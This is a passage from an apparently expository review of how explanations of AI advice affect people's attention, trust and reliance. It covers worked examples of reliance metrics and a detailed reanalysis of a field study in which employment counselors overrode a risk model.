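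Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study had too few physicians to tell whether that difference was real. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports, from a similar simulation, that disagreement drew attention to the AI's recommendation without clearly increasing attention to its explanations.

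Nagendran and colleagues' study compared four explanations shown to physicians. Adjusted for how much of the physicians' view each one took up, attention was lowest for the explanation that showed each feature's importance and highest for the one that showed examples from the training data. The physicians rated the explanation with training examples the least useful, which suggests that asking people which explanation helped them is a poor way to find out which one they looked at.

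An explanation can also prompt people to check the evidence again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 medical students and doctors judge whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 X-rays and wrong for six. Half of the participants could click to open a card listing which part of the X-ray to check and what signs to look for, but the card did not give another verdict.

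When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often than people without it, and looked at the X-ray for longer. In the scheduling study, explanations were associated with less attention to the schedule. The results probably differed because the card showed doctors where to look, while an explanation like "reduction of overstaffing" gave planners a conclusion to accept. However, the AI was wrong on the same six X-rays for everyone, so something about those images may have made the card especially useful.

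These studies tracked attention to whole areas of a display. A direct test of the mechanism would first record each person's beliefs about every feature, then measure how long they look at each line of the explanation. If Wan and colleagues are right, people should spend longer on the line that contradicts their beliefs, and less time on the others, than they would without the conflict.

### When people choose to read an explanation

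People may not read an explanation if they already agree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people spent only about 54 percent as long on their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their first choice as when it didn't. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 percent of the people tested this way missed it. All of them had already made the same choice as the AI on that case, so they had little reason to read further.

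Time spent is only a rough measure of attention. People who had no explanation to read slowed down by a similar proportion after a disagreement, so at least some of the extra time probably went into reconsidering the answer.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) report a similar habit among clinicians. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, they showed 16 HIV clinicians a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. One clinician said they might click for an explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and they would have said moderate or low, but probably wouldn't bother if the two ratings matched. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern but quote only this participant in support.

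Rahman and colleagues also conclude that senior clinicians may consult explanations mainly when the output is unexpected or new to them. Only two of their 14 interviewees mentioned experience as affecting the need for explanations. Both studies asked people about prototypes, and what clinicians say they would do may not match what they do on a busy ward. In Nagendran and colleagues' simulation, physicians didn't clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

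If people do behave this way, a click-to-open explanation will reveal only some conflicts. The loan officer in the example agrees with the 29 percent and has no reason to click, so the dispute over tenure stays hidden. More worryingly, someone who makes the same mistake as the model won't see the reasons that might have exposed it. Always displaying the explanation avoids this, but it also shows disputed features to people who had no doubts about the prediction.

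Habit also affects where people look. The clinicians in Wu and colleagues' study first looked for viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, which they check in every patient. They would easily notice a dispute over one of those measures, but might miss an unfamiliar feature lower on the screen even if the model gave it more weight than those measures.

### Filtering an explanation by what people consider relevant

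When people explain things to each other, they rarely list every cause. They pick the ones they think the listener needs. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, built a system that does something similar with feature attributions, and they distinguish three possible goals for the selection:

- Relevance favors features that the person would consider important to the task.
- Abnormality favors features that would surprise the person, much like the gap rule in the loan example.
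- Changeability favors features that someone could act on, such as how often a loan applicant applies for credit.

They tested the relevance goal on movie reviews. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative with help from an AI. The AI highlighted the ten words that mattered most to its prediction, in blue for positive and red for negative. A second, much simpler model used people's feedback on ten sample reviews to learn which words they considered relevant. The system then grayed out the highlighted words that this second model classed as irrelevant.

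The first experiment, with 118 people, found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09), partly because of the feedback people gave. People who had to list important words from scratch named only about 11 each, mostly positive, and the system then grayed out useful words such as "best." People who could approve or reject the AI's highlighted words approved about 52.

In the second experiment, with 161 people, Lai and colleagues pooled those approvals and applied them to everyone. On randomly chosen reviews, filtering raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 percent. It also reduced over-reliance, the rate at which people followed the AI when it was wrong, from 44.4 to 31.5 percent. On the 20 fixed reviews from the first experiment, filtering again brought no gain. The researchers attribute this to the set of reviews, because most of the mistakes had come from just two of them.

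The gain on random reviews would probably be smaller in normal use. The researchers deliberately chose reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, whereas it was right on 85.2 percent of its ordinary test set. The reported rates imply that people were right on 93.6 percent of the reviews the AI got right without the filter, and on 95.1 percent with it. Weighting these figures by the AI's ordinary accuracy gives

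$$0.852 \times 93.6 + 0.148 \times 55.6 \approx 88.0$$

$$0.852 \times 95.1 + 0.148 \times 68.5 \approx 91.2$$

so the improvement shrinks from about 7 percentage points to about 3.

Filtering may have worked by changing the balance of colors. When the AI was wrong, graying out irrelevant words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 percent. The words the system grayed out most often included "this," "is" and "movie," which don't indicate whether a review is positive. A participant could have done better just by noticing that fewer words were in the wrong color.

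The same filter would leave tenure highlighted for the loan officer, because it selects features by relevance and ignores direction, and the officer thinks tenure matters a great deal but in the opposite direction from the model. It would probably gray out recent credit applications, which the officer thinks add one point and to which the model assigns three. If the model is right about those, the filter would draw attention away from something the officer could have learned. Lai and colleagues recognized this drawback, and chose to gray words out instead of deleting them so that people could still see what the AI had used. Fluent English speakers are also very good at judging which words matter in a movie review, and loan officers may not judge financial features as well.

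The crime analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), who use a tool to judge whether the same person committed several crimes, wanted to remove features they considered irrelevant to the case. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares explanations that differ in how many features they show and how well those features match people's prior beliefs, and predicts that the match affects how much people value an explanation. If people prefer explanations that match their beliefs, designers who rely on user ratings will tend to remove the disputed features.

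## How are trust and reliance measured?

User ratings reveal little about whether an explanation helps, so researchers also ask people how much they trust the model and record what they do with its advice. The trust people report can differ from the trust their actions suggest.

Few studies measure people's trust in AI advice, their use of it and their performance together. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. Twenty studies measured attitudes such as trust, 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, and 33 measured how well they performed. Only five measured all three.

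### What trust questionnaires ask about

In a trust questionnaire, people mark how far they agree with a list of statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and researchers average the answers. Many of the statements come from outside AI research. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used list of twelve statements about automated systems in general. McKnight and colleagues designed theirs in 2002 to study whether people would do business with a website. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used McKnight's list to evaluate an AI fact-checker. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapted four statements, mostly from research on buyers and sellers.

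| What the statement concerns | Example | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about ability | "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support." | Schemmer and colleagues |
| Belief about motives | "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." | Schemmer and colleagues |
| Feeling | "I am wary of the system." | Jian and colleagues |
| Intention | Willingness to depend on the information provided (paraphrased) | McKnight and colleagues |

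One person's answers can differ across these rows. The loan officer may believe that the model predicts well, but feel uneasy about it and intend to ignore it for anyone from the town where the factory closed. These differences can't be seen in an average score. The statement about motives is especially hard to interpret, because a loan model has no motives and the officer may be rating the bank that bought it.

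In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants' answers to the four statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. Alpha is close to 1 when answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, so this is a good sign that the statements measure one thing. It doesn't establish that they measure trust, or that the answers predict what people do.

Researchers can disagree about what the same scores measure. The original paper on the fact-checking experiment describes its scores as trust. Jingyi Sun, who worked on the experiment, reprints the paper in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which describes the scores as "subjective reliance." Both labels are defensible because the questionnaire covers beliefs about a system and intentions to depend on it.

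Some researchers infer trust from people's behavior instead of using a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis call this demonstrated trust, as opposed to the perceived trust that people report. This approach avoids the problem of vague questionnaire statements. But if following advice counts as trust, researchers can't use the data to test whether trust makes people follow advice.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

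The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, eight of the 18 studies that measured clinicians' actions used some form of agreement. The rate requires only the advice and the final decision, so a bank could calculate it from its ordinary records.

Measuring reliance by how often people's final decisions match a model's advice has a weakness, because people often agree with the model before they see its advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four diagnostic studies. Final decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81 percent of the time. The researchers also used a measure of agreement between raters to calculate how much closer the practitioners came to the AI's answers after seeing them.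 The largest increase in agreement was only 0.27, for X-rays.

To find out whether advice changed anything, researchers need the person's first answer. The switch rate counts only the cases in which that answer differed from the advice:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person moved to the model's answer}}{\text{cases in which the person first disagreed with the model}}$$

For numerical judgments, weight of advice measures how far the person moved:

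$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 32 percent, sees the model's estimate of 12 percent, and settles on 27 percent. The weight of advice is (27 − 32)/(12 − 32), or 0.25, so the officer moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully.

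If the officer went up to 37 percent instead, the result would be −0.25. A disputed explanation could plausibly cause this by reminding the officer of the closed factory. Campagner and colleagues write the formula with absolute values, which would turn −0.25 into 0.25 and make a move away from the advice look like a move toward it. The measure is also erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice, and undefined when they are equal.

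Neither the switch rate nor weight of advice accounts for whether the advice was right, so a person who always switches to bad advice would get the same score as one who always switches to good advice.

### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose a bank officer decides on 100 loan applications, sees the model's advice on each, and decides again. Suppose also that the bank somehow learns the right answer in every case.

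| First answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

Two other patterns are possible, in which the officer abandons an answer that the model shares, but they never occur in this example. The officer is right 65 times at first and 69 times at the end. The model is right 75 times.

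Over-reliance and under-reliance now depend on which cases count. Many researchers count every piece of wrong advice that a person ends up following, including the ten cases in which the officer had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. They propose two ratios:

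$$\text{relative AI reliance (RAIR)} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
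| Agreement rate | (50 + 10 + 10 + 6) / 100 | 76% |
| Switch rate | (10 + 6) / 40 | 40% |
| Over-reliance, counting all wrong advice | (10 + 6) / 25 | 64% |
| Over-reliance, excluding initial agreement | 6 / 15 | 40% |
| Under-reliance, counting all right advice | 15 / 75 | 20% |
| Under-reliance, excluding initial agreement | 15 / 25 | 60% |
| RAIR | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| RSR | 9 / 15 | 60% |

The officer seems to have a serious over-reliance problem if all the advice counts, but under-reliance looks worse if only the disagreements count. A bank that read just one pair of figures could easily train its staff in the wrong direction.

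A second officer with the same first answers might also switch 16 times, but 13 times to right advice and three times to wrong advice. The agreement rate is still 76 percent and the switch rate still 40 percent, so neither measure distinguishes the two officers. But the second officer makes 75 right decisions instead of 69, and has a RAIR of 52 percent and an RSR of 80 percent.

The first officer had a RAIR of 40 percent and an RSR of 60 percent, which means the officer switched in 40 percent of the cases where the model was right and also in 40 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The officer was no better than chance at recognizing good advice, and improved only because the model was right in most of their disagreements. Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 100 percent, the person's switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right.

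Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. Half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that influenced the AI. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6 percent and RSR was 71.9 percent. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But when people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1 percent) as when it was right (29.6 percent). This suggests that they could hardly tell good advice from bad and didn't switch very often.

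With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9 percent (p = 0.05), while RSR did not detectably change (69.5 percent, p = 0.54). Their sum of 108.3 percent suggests a small gain in telling good advice from bad, but Schemmer and colleagues did not test the sum.

Explanations can also raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher than people who saw feature-based explanations. Their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

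A combined score, which counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, can rise because people follow a usually accurate model more often, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

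Campagner and colleagues object that both ratios are imprecise because they exclude so many cases. The officer's RSR is calculated from 15 of the 100 decisions, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 35 to 80 percent. The bank would need several hundred decisions to learn much about how this officer handles bad advice.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Each of these measures scores a decision by its outcome. But an officer who follows advice that is right nine times in ten hasn't necessarily made a mistake when the advice turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it.

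They also point out that counting outcomes can lead to contradictory diagnoses. The first officer got 69 decisions right, six fewer than if the officer had followed the model every time, which suggests under-reliance. But 16 of the officer's 31 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from the person's own. For our officer, that is 16 out of 40, or 40 percent. To work out the right level, we need to know what might have helped the officer judge the advice. Suppose the 40 disagreements split up as follows:

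| Applicants | Officer right | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the factory town | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| From elsewhere | 3 | 21 | 24 |

A rational decision-maker who knew these odds would keep the officer's answer for the factory town and take the model's for everyone else. This would get 12 + 21 = 33 disagreements right. Adding the 50 cases in which both were right from the start gives 83 correct decisions. The best reliance level is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, so the officer under-relies on the model.

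Guo and colleagues then ask how well a rational decision-maker would do with the officer's own reliance level. Limited to accepting the model's answer 16 times, this decision-maker would do so only for applicants from elsewhere and expect to be right in 14 of those cases. Keeping the officer's answer would give one more right decision among the other eight applicants from elsewhere and 12 among those from the factory town. Adding the 50 right answers that the officer and the model share brings the expected total to 77.

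| Decision-maker | Symbol | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model, the better single source | $R_\varnothing$ | 75 |
| Rational, with free choice of when to follow it | $R$ | 83 |
| Rational, but follows it in only 16 disagreements | $R^m$ | 77 |
| The officer | $B$ | 69 |

The officer falls 14 decisions short of the best attainable result. Six of those come from following the model too rarely, and eight from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each part by the most that combining the two sources could add, which here is 83 − 75 = 8:

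$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{8}{8} = 1$$

The two losses need different remedies. Telling the officer that the model is right 75 percent of the time might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, the officer would need help recognizing which applicants the model is wrong about, and a disagreement over tenure might be a clue.

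When Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments, it changed how they interpreted the results. In one, Bansal and colleagues had tested explanations on multiple-choice law school admission questions and suspected that over-reliance caused the lack of improvement. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice, and none of the explanations significantly reduced that loss.

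In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their answers to the AI's, so no explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people made better use of the AI when they estimated a probability than when they answered yes or no.

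The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues' main results use an upper limit, which assumes the rational decision-maker already knows the outcomes in the data. In the loan example, this decision-maker would settle all 40 disagreements correctly and reach 90 instead of 83, which no real officer could do. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark.

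Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance covers accepting good advice but not rejecting bad advice. This is a reasonable objection to the reliance level on its own, but discrimination loss includes both mistakes, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice.

Under this method, an explanation can't raise the benchmark, because it contains nothing that a rational decision-maker couldn't already work out from the case and the model's advice. It can only help real people get closer to the benchmark. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it decides, as SHAP and LIME do.

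### When trust and reliance come apart

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 clinicians diagnosed patients from a description and a photo of the throat. On the first four cases they had the Centor score, a standard checklist for estimating the probability of strep throat. On four other cases they had advice from a simulated AI, with one of three kinds of supporting information. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each case.

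| Support | Agreement with the advice | Average trust | Healthy patients referred for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 42% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 63% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 76% | 4.82 | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI far more often than with the Centor score, but in two of the three AI groups they reported significantly less trust. The third group, which saw similar cases, showed no significant difference in trust.

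The comparison with the Centor score is weaker than this large split suggests, because the AI stated whether the patient had strep throat, while the score gave only a probability. For patients who had the disease, that probability was 11 to 17 percent, and the researchers counted a positive diagnosis as agreement. A clinician who saw a 15 percent chance of strep and answered "negative" was therefore counted as disagreeing with the score, though many people would say the clinician had followed it.

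Comparing the AI groups with each other avoids this problem, because they received the same advice on the same cases. Clinicians who saw similar cases agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw feature contributions (76 versus 63 percent), but their trust ratings did not differ detectably. Similarly, in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations raised RAIR by nine percentage points, while average trust barely changed (4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them).

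The last column of the table makes reliance harder to judge. Clinicians were more willing to give the AI's diagnosis but, in two of the three groups, also more likely to order a test to confirm that a healthy patient was healthy. Judged by their diagnoses alone, they relied on the AI more, but the extra testing might suggest the opposite. The AI's advice was always right, so the study couldn't show whether clinicians would have followed wrong advice.

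Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment measured trust and several kinds of use in the same people. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdicts, which were right half the time. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open two documents that the AI had drawn on. After each claim they reported what had informed their choice, and they filled in the trust questionnaire at the end.

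People with higher trust scores used the AI's verdicts more often (r = .43) and were slightly more likely to say they had used its explanations (r = .26). They were less likely to say they had used the documents (r = −.29). A correlation of .26 means that trust accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in how often people reported using explanations. What people said they used may also differ from what affected them.

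The correlation of .43 is also hard to reconcile with the correlations within groups. Warren and colleagues report that trust and agreement with the AI were negatively correlated in each of the three explanation groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). These could combine into a correlation of .43 only if the groups differed greatly in both average trust and average agreement, and they did not. Unless the two analyses measured agreement differently, at least one of them probably contains an error. The thesis version repeats these figures.

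More trust wouldn't necessarily be better, even if trust and agreement were reliably linked. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, which is what a hospital should want. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes a related criticism of research that equates reliance with decision quality.

### A design for studying conflicts

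None of these measures records whether the person and the model disagree about a feature. To find the effect of such a conflict, an experiment must independently vary whether the explanation contradicts the person's belief and whether the model's advice is right. Existing experiments tend to do only part of this. Warren and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, but not whether it conflicted with a prior belief. Park and colleagues separated agreement on answers from agreement on reasons, but used moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer.

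In a version of the study using loan decisions, researchers would first ask each loan officer whether each feature, such as long tenure, raises or lowers the risk of default, and by how much. They would then choose some cases where the model's use of a feature matches that officer's belief and some where it contradicts it, with right and wrong advice in both groups. The officer would answer each case once, then again after seeing the advice and explanation.

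Suppose the share of disagreements in which officers switch to the model's answer comes out in one of these ways:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict over a feature | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Conflict, if it helps officers judge the advice | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Conflict, if it makes officers resist all advice | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

In the second and third rows, officers reject more wrong advice than they do without a conflict, but they have become better at telling right advice from wrong only in the second row. A study that used only wrong advice would make both rows look like a success, and one that used only right advice would not show the benefit in the second row.

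Cases that produce a conflict may also be harder than other cases. To allow for this, researchers could take officers who hold the same belief and randomly choose which of them see the disputed feature in the explanation. When the model's advice is wrong, the most informative errors are those it would not have made without the disputed relation. If the model errs because its data omit a pending lawsuit, an officer can't detect the mistake by disagreeing with how the model uses tenure.

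Asking officers for their beliefs about tenure just before they see an explanation may make them more likely to notice tenure in it. To reduce this effect, researchers can ask several days earlier and include many features. They can also skip the questions for some officers and compare the two groups. Another option is to estimate the weight an officer gives each feature by regression on past decisions, which avoids the questions but requires many decisions.

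Some conflicts don't show up in decisions. In the earlier example of the applicant with twenty years in one job, the officer and the model both estimated a 29 percent risk but disagreed about tenure. The switch rate, RAIR and RSR all exclude such a case, and weight of advice is undefined. Researchers would have to ask the officer about tenure again to find out whether the explanation had any effect.

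## What happened when job counselors saw explanations they disagreed with?

The best-known field evidence on these conflicts comes from an experiment that Wan and colleagues ran at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. People who lost their jobs had to register with the service to receive financial support. At registration, a counselor rated each person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) describes how ratings like these help counselors choose what support to offer.

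The study almost certainly took place in Portugal. Wan and colleagues don't name the country, but the labels on the counselors' screen are in Portuguese. Daum (2019), a thesis from the Lisbon university where most of the researchers worked, describes the Portuguese service's own project to predict the same risk.

### What the counselors saw

The researchers built a model with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model used 95 features, 89 about the job seeker and six about the job center. It gave each person a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high.

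The researchers randomly chose three of the six participating job centers to receive explanations. The 77 counselors at the other three centers saw only the score and the rating. The 79 counselors at the chosen centers also saw a panel headed "Principais Factores" (main factors), which used SHAP to list six features and their effects on the risk. All six features raised the risk when the rating was high and lowered it when the rating was low. For a medium rating, the panel listed three features that raised the risk and three that lowered it.

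Every counselor then kept the model's rating or replaced it, and recorded their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

### How the researchers found the disputed feature

Nobody asked the counselors what they believed about unemployment. Wan and colleagues inferred it from the control group, whose counselors had seen the model's ratings but no explanations. They used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients:

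$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \Bigl[\text{error}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|\Bigr]$$

The penalty sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, leaving a short list of features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the list shorter. The researchers set $\lambda$ by repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest.

The researchers first regressed the model's predictions on the job seekers' features. This gave a simple summary of the model, close to what a counselor might conclude from seeing many ratings. Then they regressed whether counselors lowered, kept or raised the ratings on the same features. If counselors often lowered the ratings of people with some feature, the researchers took this as a sign that counselors believed the feature reduces risk.

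Nine features survived in each regression. The table shows some of them, with a dash where LASSO dropped the feature:

| Feature | Model predicts high risk | Counselor lowers the rating | Counselor raises the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives social integration subsidy | +1.163 | – | – |
| Over 56 | +0.518 | – | – |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | +0.347 | – | – |
| College education | +0.127 | +0.464 | −0.389 |
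| Has a personal employment plan | – | +0.196 | −0.065 |
| Was a student | – | +0.099 | −0.037 |

Only college education and age appeared in both lists, and age had almost no relation to what counselors did. The conflict was over college education, which raised the model's predicted risk, though by less than the subsidy or being over 56 did. It was also the feature most strongly associated with overrides. Other things equal, the odds that a counselor lowered a rating instead of keeping it were about 1.7 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates.

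This pattern is indirect evidence of a belief and could have other causes. A counselor might agree that college raises the risk but think the model gives it too much weight. That counselor would also lower graduates' ratings, but would disagree with the model only about the size of the effect, not its direction. The service's rules also required counselors to look at an older model's rating. If the older model rated graduates lower, some overrides may have followed that rating rather than the counselors' own beliefs.

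There is a statistical problem as well. A counselor can only lower a high rating and can only raise a low one. Suppose counselors have no views about education and override one rating in five at random. Suppose also that the model rates 60 of every 100 graduates as high and 40 as low, and does the reverse for everyone else:

| | Ratings lowered | Ratings raised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 graduates | 12 | 8 |
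| 100 others | 8 | 12 |

These counselors would appear to believe that college reduces risk. The regression of overrides did not account for the model's rating, so it could pick up this pattern. Wan and colleagues' 2022 paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, lists the social integration subsidy among the features that led counselors to lower ratings, although people with the subsidy also tended to end up with a high final rating. This odd result suggests that the regression may have picked up such a pattern for at least one feature.

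The problem probably doesn't account for the whole college result. If it did, the features that most increased the model's predictions should dominate the list of overrides, but two of them, the subsidy and being over 56, are missing from that list in the later paper. Counselors probably thought that graduates were at less risk than the model predicted, but it is less certain that they thought college protects people from long-term unemployment.

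### How accuracy changed

Wan and colleagues then looked at 5,728 cases in which the model predicted high risk. They counted a counselor's decision as right if the counselor kept the high rating and the person became long-term unemployed, or if the counselor lowered the rating and the person did not.

The regression compares cases where college was among the six listed features with cases where it wasn't. Control-group counselors saw no list, but the researchers could work out what it would have contained. With $E = 1$ for counselors who saw explanations and $C = 1$ for cases with college on the list, the regression is

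$$\text{accuracy} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 E + \gamma_2 C + \gamma_3 (E \times C) + \gamma_4\,\text{risk score} + \text{quarter} + \varepsilon$$

Seeing an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when college, the disputed feature, was not on the list and by 13.9 points when it was. The first effect is $\gamma_1$, estimated at −0.035 (p < 0.05). The second is $\gamma_1 + \gamma_3$, with $\gamma_3$ estimated at −0.104 (p < 0.001).

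A second regression separates the ratings that counselors kept from those they overrode. Adding up its coefficients gives the effect of explanations on accuracy in each of four situations:

| | College not listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor kept the high rating | −2.4 points | −2.4 − 4.9 = −7.3 points |
| Counselor overrode it | −2.4 + 4.7 = +2.3 points | −2.4 − 4.9 + 4.7 − 16.6 = −19.2 points |

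Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from overrides. The estimate of −16.6 was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the estimate of −4.9 was not.

The split is harder to interpret than it looks, because counselors saw the explanation before deciding whether to override the model's rating. If what they saw didn't affect what later happened to the person, an explanation could change accuracy only by changing which ratings counselors overrode. Keeping a high-risk rating, for example, would be equally right or wrong whatever the counselor saw.

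Suppose there are 100 high-risk graduates, of whom 60 will become long-term unemployed. Two groups of counselors each override 40 of the ratings:

| | Right when kept | Right when overridden | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 48 of 60 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 76% |
| With explanations | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60% |

The second group overrode the ratings of eight people who stayed unemployed instead of eight who found work, and this single kind of mistake lowered its accuracy in both columns. The −7.3 and −19.2 may likewise both result from poor choices about which ratings to override. Counselors who saw explanations may also have overridden more or fewer ratings, but Wan and colleagues don't report how often each group did so. The overall figure of −13.9 doesn't have this problem because it doesn't divide cases by what the counselor chose.

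Poor sorting is what the researchers' theory of diverted attention predicts, but counselors could also have sorted people badly for other reasons.

### How confidence changed

The same sums for confidence, in points on the five-point scale, are:

| | College not listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor kept the high rating | −0.006 | −0.006 + 0.171 = +0.165 |
| Counselor overrode it | −0.006 + 0.108 = +0.102 | −0.006 + 0.171 + 0.108 − 0.331 = −0.058 |

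When college was on the list of features, explanations made counselors more confident when they kept the model's rating and very slightly less confident when they overrode it, which Wan and colleagues describe as a polarizing effect. The regression coefficient of −0.331 is large because it mostly cancels increases in other terms. Counselors who saw the disputed feature and overrode the model were almost exactly as confident as their counterparts in the control group, although they were 19 points less accurate.

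Conversely, the 2022 paper examined what happens to confidence when an explanation lists causes that counselors already believe in. Wan and colleagues again used LASSO, this time to find the seven features that best predicted counselors' final ratings. These included age, the social integration subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. The researchers treated the seven as the causes that counselors considered strong, and counted how many appeared among the six features in each explanation.

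They then compared explanations that listed at least four of the seven with explanations that listed none. The average confidence scores implied by their regression are:

| | None of the seven listed | Four or more listed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (list not shown) | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counselors shown the list | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

Showing the list changed confidence by 0.28 points more when it matched the counselors' supposed beliefs. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with existing beliefs. In their example, an employer sees two candidates with the same predicted performance, one explained by a PhD and the other by an online certificate. An employer who values PhDs more will feel surer of the first prediction and hire that candidate.

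Most of the 0.28-point gap came from explanations that matched none of the seven, which lowered confidence by 0.25 points. Explanations with four or more matches barely raised it. The gap between explanations with four or more matches and those with two or fewer was only 0.03 points. Unfamiliar explanations seem to have unsettled counselors more than familiar ones reassured them.

Confidence increased more clearly when counselors raised the model's rating. The researchers found six features that tended to go with these overrides, including having only a ninth-grade education. When an explanation listed at least two of these features, counselors who saw it were 0.18 points more confident in raising the rating than counselors who didn't.

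The match between explanations and beliefs is only approximate. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, counselors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's, so the seven "strong causes" partly reflect the model. A match may mean only that the explanation was typical, with the features counselors saw on most days.

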